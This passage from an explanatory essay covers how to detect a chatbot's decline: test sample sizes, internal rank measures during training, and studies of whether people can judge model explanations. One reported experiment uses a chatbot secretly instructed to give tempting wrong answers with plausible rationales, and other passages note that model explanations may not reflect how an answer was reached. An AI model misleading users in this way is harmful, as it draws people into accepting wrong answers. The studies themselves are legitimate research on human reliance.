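Suppose, as an invented example, that 4.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. The fall is still 1.5 points, but the test needs about 2,600 questions instead of 13,000. The reduction is smaller when the two versions disagree often, and it disappears if their results are unrelated. The tester should also keep the questions private, because a later model might have memorised them.

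Repeating the test creates another problem. If someone compares versions once a week at the 5% level and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent comparisons is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A sensible tester would treat the first alarm as a reason to run more questions.

Even a large set of test questions can miss a real fault. The routing error at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of requests. If all of those had produced wrong answers, a score of 75% would have fallen to 74.4%, and detecting that drop would take more than 80,000 questions per version. The faults of 2026 affected Claude Code but not the API, the service through which other programs use the model, so testing through the API would have missed them. The bug that deleted reasoning also appeared only after an hour of idleness, which a test made of single questions never includes.

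### Measuring damage inside the model

A developer can also look inside the model during training, before it answers any test. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, examined a popular way of doing this. As a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Rank measures roughly how many directions the arrows spread over. One such measure, RankMe, is

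RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the total spread that lies along direction k. If the arrows spread evenly over 50 directions, RankMe is 50. Research on image models has taught developers to expect a damaged model to use fewer directions, so they treat a falling rank as an alarm.

Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in several harmful ways and found that this rule can fail. In one run, the model was trained on the same eight examples over and over. Its loss on text outside the training set was 4.43, compared with 2.53 for a healthy run, which means that the probability it gave the correct next token was about 1% instead of about 8% (as a geometric mean). But a version of RankMe rose from 813 to 878, so anyone checking only for falling rank would have rated the most damaged model as the healthiest.

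When Wang instead raised the learning rate fifteenfold, the same measure fell if the calculation first subtracted the average vector. Without that step, the measure rose in two of the three runs.

The obvious fix is to track several measures and raise an alarm when any of them moves too far in either direction. Wang started three healthy runs and branched each into one healthy and three damaging kinds of training. For each run, Wang set the alarm thresholds using only the healthy branches of the other two. The alarm went off on all nine damaged branches within 60 training steps, but also on all three healthy ones. It went off earlier than a simple check of loss on unseen text only once, by ten steps.

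One of the "damaging" treatments was training on school maths problems at a high learning rate. The model got better at predicting maths text and worse at predicting the general instructions it had learned before. An alarm is correct in this case, because the model has changed, but the developer still has to decide whether the gain in maths justifies the loss on general instructions.

These results come from one model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the evidence for the rise in rank comes from one kind of damage. Wang measured how well the model predicted text but didn't test its reasoning or train it on junk posts. The paper's most practical result is that the simpler check, loss on unseen text, did better. It needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the correct next token, and it raised no false alarms on the healthy branches. A developer still can't assume that this check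 would detect a loss of step-by-step reasoning in a model that still predicts ordinary text well.

### Which checks a user can run

How a chatbot's decline can be found depends mostly on the investigator's access. Someone with only a chat window can rerun saved questions, while the company that runs the chatbot can also change one component at a time.

| Check | Chat user | Developer using the API | Company that trains the model |
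|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 fixed questions, for a large fall | Yes, by hand | Yes | Yes |
| Thousands of questions, for a small fall | Hardly | Yes, at a cost | Yes |
| Old and new versions side by side | Only from saved replies | While the old version remains available | Yes |
| Removing lines from the company's system prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Rank, or loss on unseen text | No | Only if the model's parameters are public | Yes |
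| A control model trained on other data | No | No | Yes |

A chat user who wants to try this needs to start while the chatbot still seems fine, and should record the date, the model's name and the effort setting with each reply. If the score later falls, the user should restore the old settings and start a new conversation. If the score stays low, the user can send the company a few questions the chatbot used to answer well, along with the old and new replies. These are more useful than the chatbot's own account of what went wrong.

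## Experiments on people who read a model's explanation

A user who asks a chatbot for its steps still has to judge whether the reply is any good. Several research teams have tested how well people do this. Most asked participants about single answers from undamaged models, so their results are better evidence on whether tidy steps make people accept wrong answers than on whether people can spot a damaged model.

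### Explanations of answers the model had already chosen

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments that come closest to the popular test. Nature Machine Intelligence has since published the paper, according to UC Irvine (2025). The researchers had a model choose an answer, then prompted it again to explain that answer. Participants read these after-the-fact explanations but did not request them.

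The 301 participants were adults in the United States. Each read 40 questions with a model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and between 50% and 63% of their answers were correct.

To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers took every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculated

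AUC = share of pairs in which the right answer received the higher confidence

On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The researchers also applied it to the probability the model assigned to its answer, which chatbots don't normally show. These are the results for the 122 participants who read ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | Participants | Model's own probability |
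|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

An AUC of 0.59 is not much use as a test. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, then

share of wrong answers caught = Φ(Φ⁻¹(share of false alarms) + √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reader who was willing to reject one right answer in five would catch only about 30% of the wrong ones. With the model's own probability, at an AUC of 0.75, the same number of false alarms would catch about 54%.

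The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies of about nine words, which gave the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure" but no reasons. The small difference could be chance, but the reasons didn't help.

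The phrases about certainty did shift people's confidence in a sensible direction. When the researchers kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, only a developer could arrange this match, and it did not make the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate.

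Few participants knew enough to correct the model. Overall, participants chose its answer in 82% of the multiple-choice trials. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary explanations with none, which Steyvers and colleagues didn't do. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta's answers, half of which were wrong, came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

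The table gives the percentage of participants who submitted the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| An explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. The increase of 4.6 points for wrong answers could be chance on its own, but the researchers' analysis found no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. (People agreed more with wrong answers to begin with because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.)

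The explanation also made people less curious. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it also gave an explanation. Someone who asks a chatbot for its steps as a first check may therefore feel satisfied and not check further.

Sources were more useful, because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The experiment's sources were real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's sources aren't always. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who had clicked on a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who hadn't, though those who clicked may simply have been more careful.

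Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

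This is a real improvement, but about seven in ten participants still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. When wrong answers came without any explanation, 73.2% accepted them, so contradictions mostly cancelled the extra trust that an explanation creates. The evidence is limited because it comes from three questions that the researchers didn't choose for this purpose and that may have been easier than the other nine.

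An earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), had only 16 participants per condition. According to Kim and colleagues, it too found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers and that inconsistencies reduced it.

### A chatbot that gave wrong answers on purpose

People might judge explanations better when they can work out the answer for themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

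Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which followed hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It added a short rationale each time. Across three experiments, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials.

In the first experiment, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for participants without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

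Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. Across their three experiments combined, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer in 73.2% of trials and overruled it correctly in 19.7%. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected its answer but gave another wrong one.

The 73.2% is easy to misread as the share of people whom the chatbot misled. The wrong answer was the one that many people give anyway, and participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot in only about half of the trials. A better estimate of the harm starts from the drop in accuracy. If the chatbot affected only people who consulted it, then its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about

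(45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

This is still a large effect for puzzles that people can check with simple arithmetic. But every answer came with a rationale, so the experiments don't show how much of the effect came from the rationale rather than the answer. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the work as a clean demonstration, not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

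People judged the model's answers better when they had a reason to check them. In the third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. This group overruled 42.3% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

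The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. A chatbot user may lose a lot from a wrong answer, but is rarely told immediately that it was wrong. Participants followed wrong answers more often if they trusted AI more, and less often if they did better on a short reasoning test.

### Readers who did find the errors

People do much better when they are asked to find a mistake and everything they need is on the page. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 participants to check ten worked solutions each to school maths problems, deciding whether each solution was correct and, if not, identifying the faulty step. The researchers assigned each person to one of four display formats for the steps.

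| Display | Errors detected | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown one step at a time, with coloured numbers | 80.6% | About 60 seconds |
| Lines resembling a computer program | 82.5% | About 60 seconds |
| A diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

Even with plain text, people found nearly three quarters of the errors. This is strong evidence that ordinary readers can check steps when the steps are short, the problems need only school arithmetic, and the problem statement contains all the facts. By contrast, most of the questions that Steyvers and colleagues used required outside knowledge, so a reader could follow the whole explanation without knowing whether its claims were true.

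The participants also knew they were looking for errors, whereas a normal user may not be looking for any. The pool contained 450 flawed solutions and 50 sound ones. If participants saw them in that proportion, someone who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, though they would still have had to find the faulty steps. We can therefore learn little from the results about how often people reject sound solutions.

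One of the nine kinds of error was a missing step, which is the closest match to thought-skipping in any of these experiments. The overall detection rates combine missing steps with the other eight kinds, such as wrong units and made-up facts.

False alarms were a problem in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). The study showed 50 participants GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, on problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic. The formats included a bare answer, a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. The researchers required all six versions to reach the correct answer on every problem, then planted a single error in some of them.

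Participants preferred the formats with a plan or smaller problems, but they found and located errors better in the plain chain of thought. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms about correct reasoning, and they sometimes reported high trust along with little willingness to check. (The planted errors in the factual problems appeared in only two of the six formats, so part of the overall difference between formats may come from the subject matter.)

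This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that structure helps, but the two teams changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the same steps and made them easier to compare with the problem. Lim and colleagues compared different kinds of reasoning text. A plan or a template adds to what the reader has to get through and may make the reasoning look more organised than it is. A user who takes a visible plan as a sign of health, which is how the junk-post study labelled it, could be reassured by the wrong feature.

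According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), ordinary users have no established way to inspect reasoning traces, even when a product shows them. Eight of the nine users it surveyed said they looked at traces sometimes or often, but the researchers had recruited people who already knew reasoning models well.

### Asking for the steps after the answer

Kim and colleagues also ran a study in which the readers themselves asked for explanations. Sixteen people each answered three questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, then went through the same questions again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step" or "Explain why your answer may be wrong".

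In the second round, participants gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a wrong one in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Most of the first answers had been right and needed no change, but roughly 11 had been wrong, and most of these stayed wrong. Participants could choose their own prompts, so we can't separate the effect of asking for steps from that of asking for sources or challenging the answer.

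In the interviews, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as an at least somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answer, four of them because the explanations were laid out step by step. Some participants with technical knowledge strongly disagreed. One said that the explanations describe "how a normal person would reach the answer", which fits the addition experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku fairly well.

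If an explanation tells people how a model works, it should help them predict what the model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with 28 participants, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

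None of these experiments tested the detection claim directly, because none asked participants to identify a model damaged by bad training data. The models were sound, and their mistakes were either ordinary ones or ones the researchers had planted. A badly damaged model might produce explanations so poor that anyone would notice, so readers would do better than these results suggest.

What readers already know would matter too. Steyvers et al. and Kim et al. recruited members of the public and mostly asked them questions they couldn't answer alone, so we can't tell from their results how a chemist would judge an explanation about chemistry.

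Whether readers notice a false explanation could also depend on the question. Among the false explanations that Churina and colleagues collected, almost any adult would reject the one about 5 × 6, but far fewer would recognize that the one about the Lusitania is false. Both came from models with the same kind of damage, yet a user who asked about the ship would probably have accepted the explanation.
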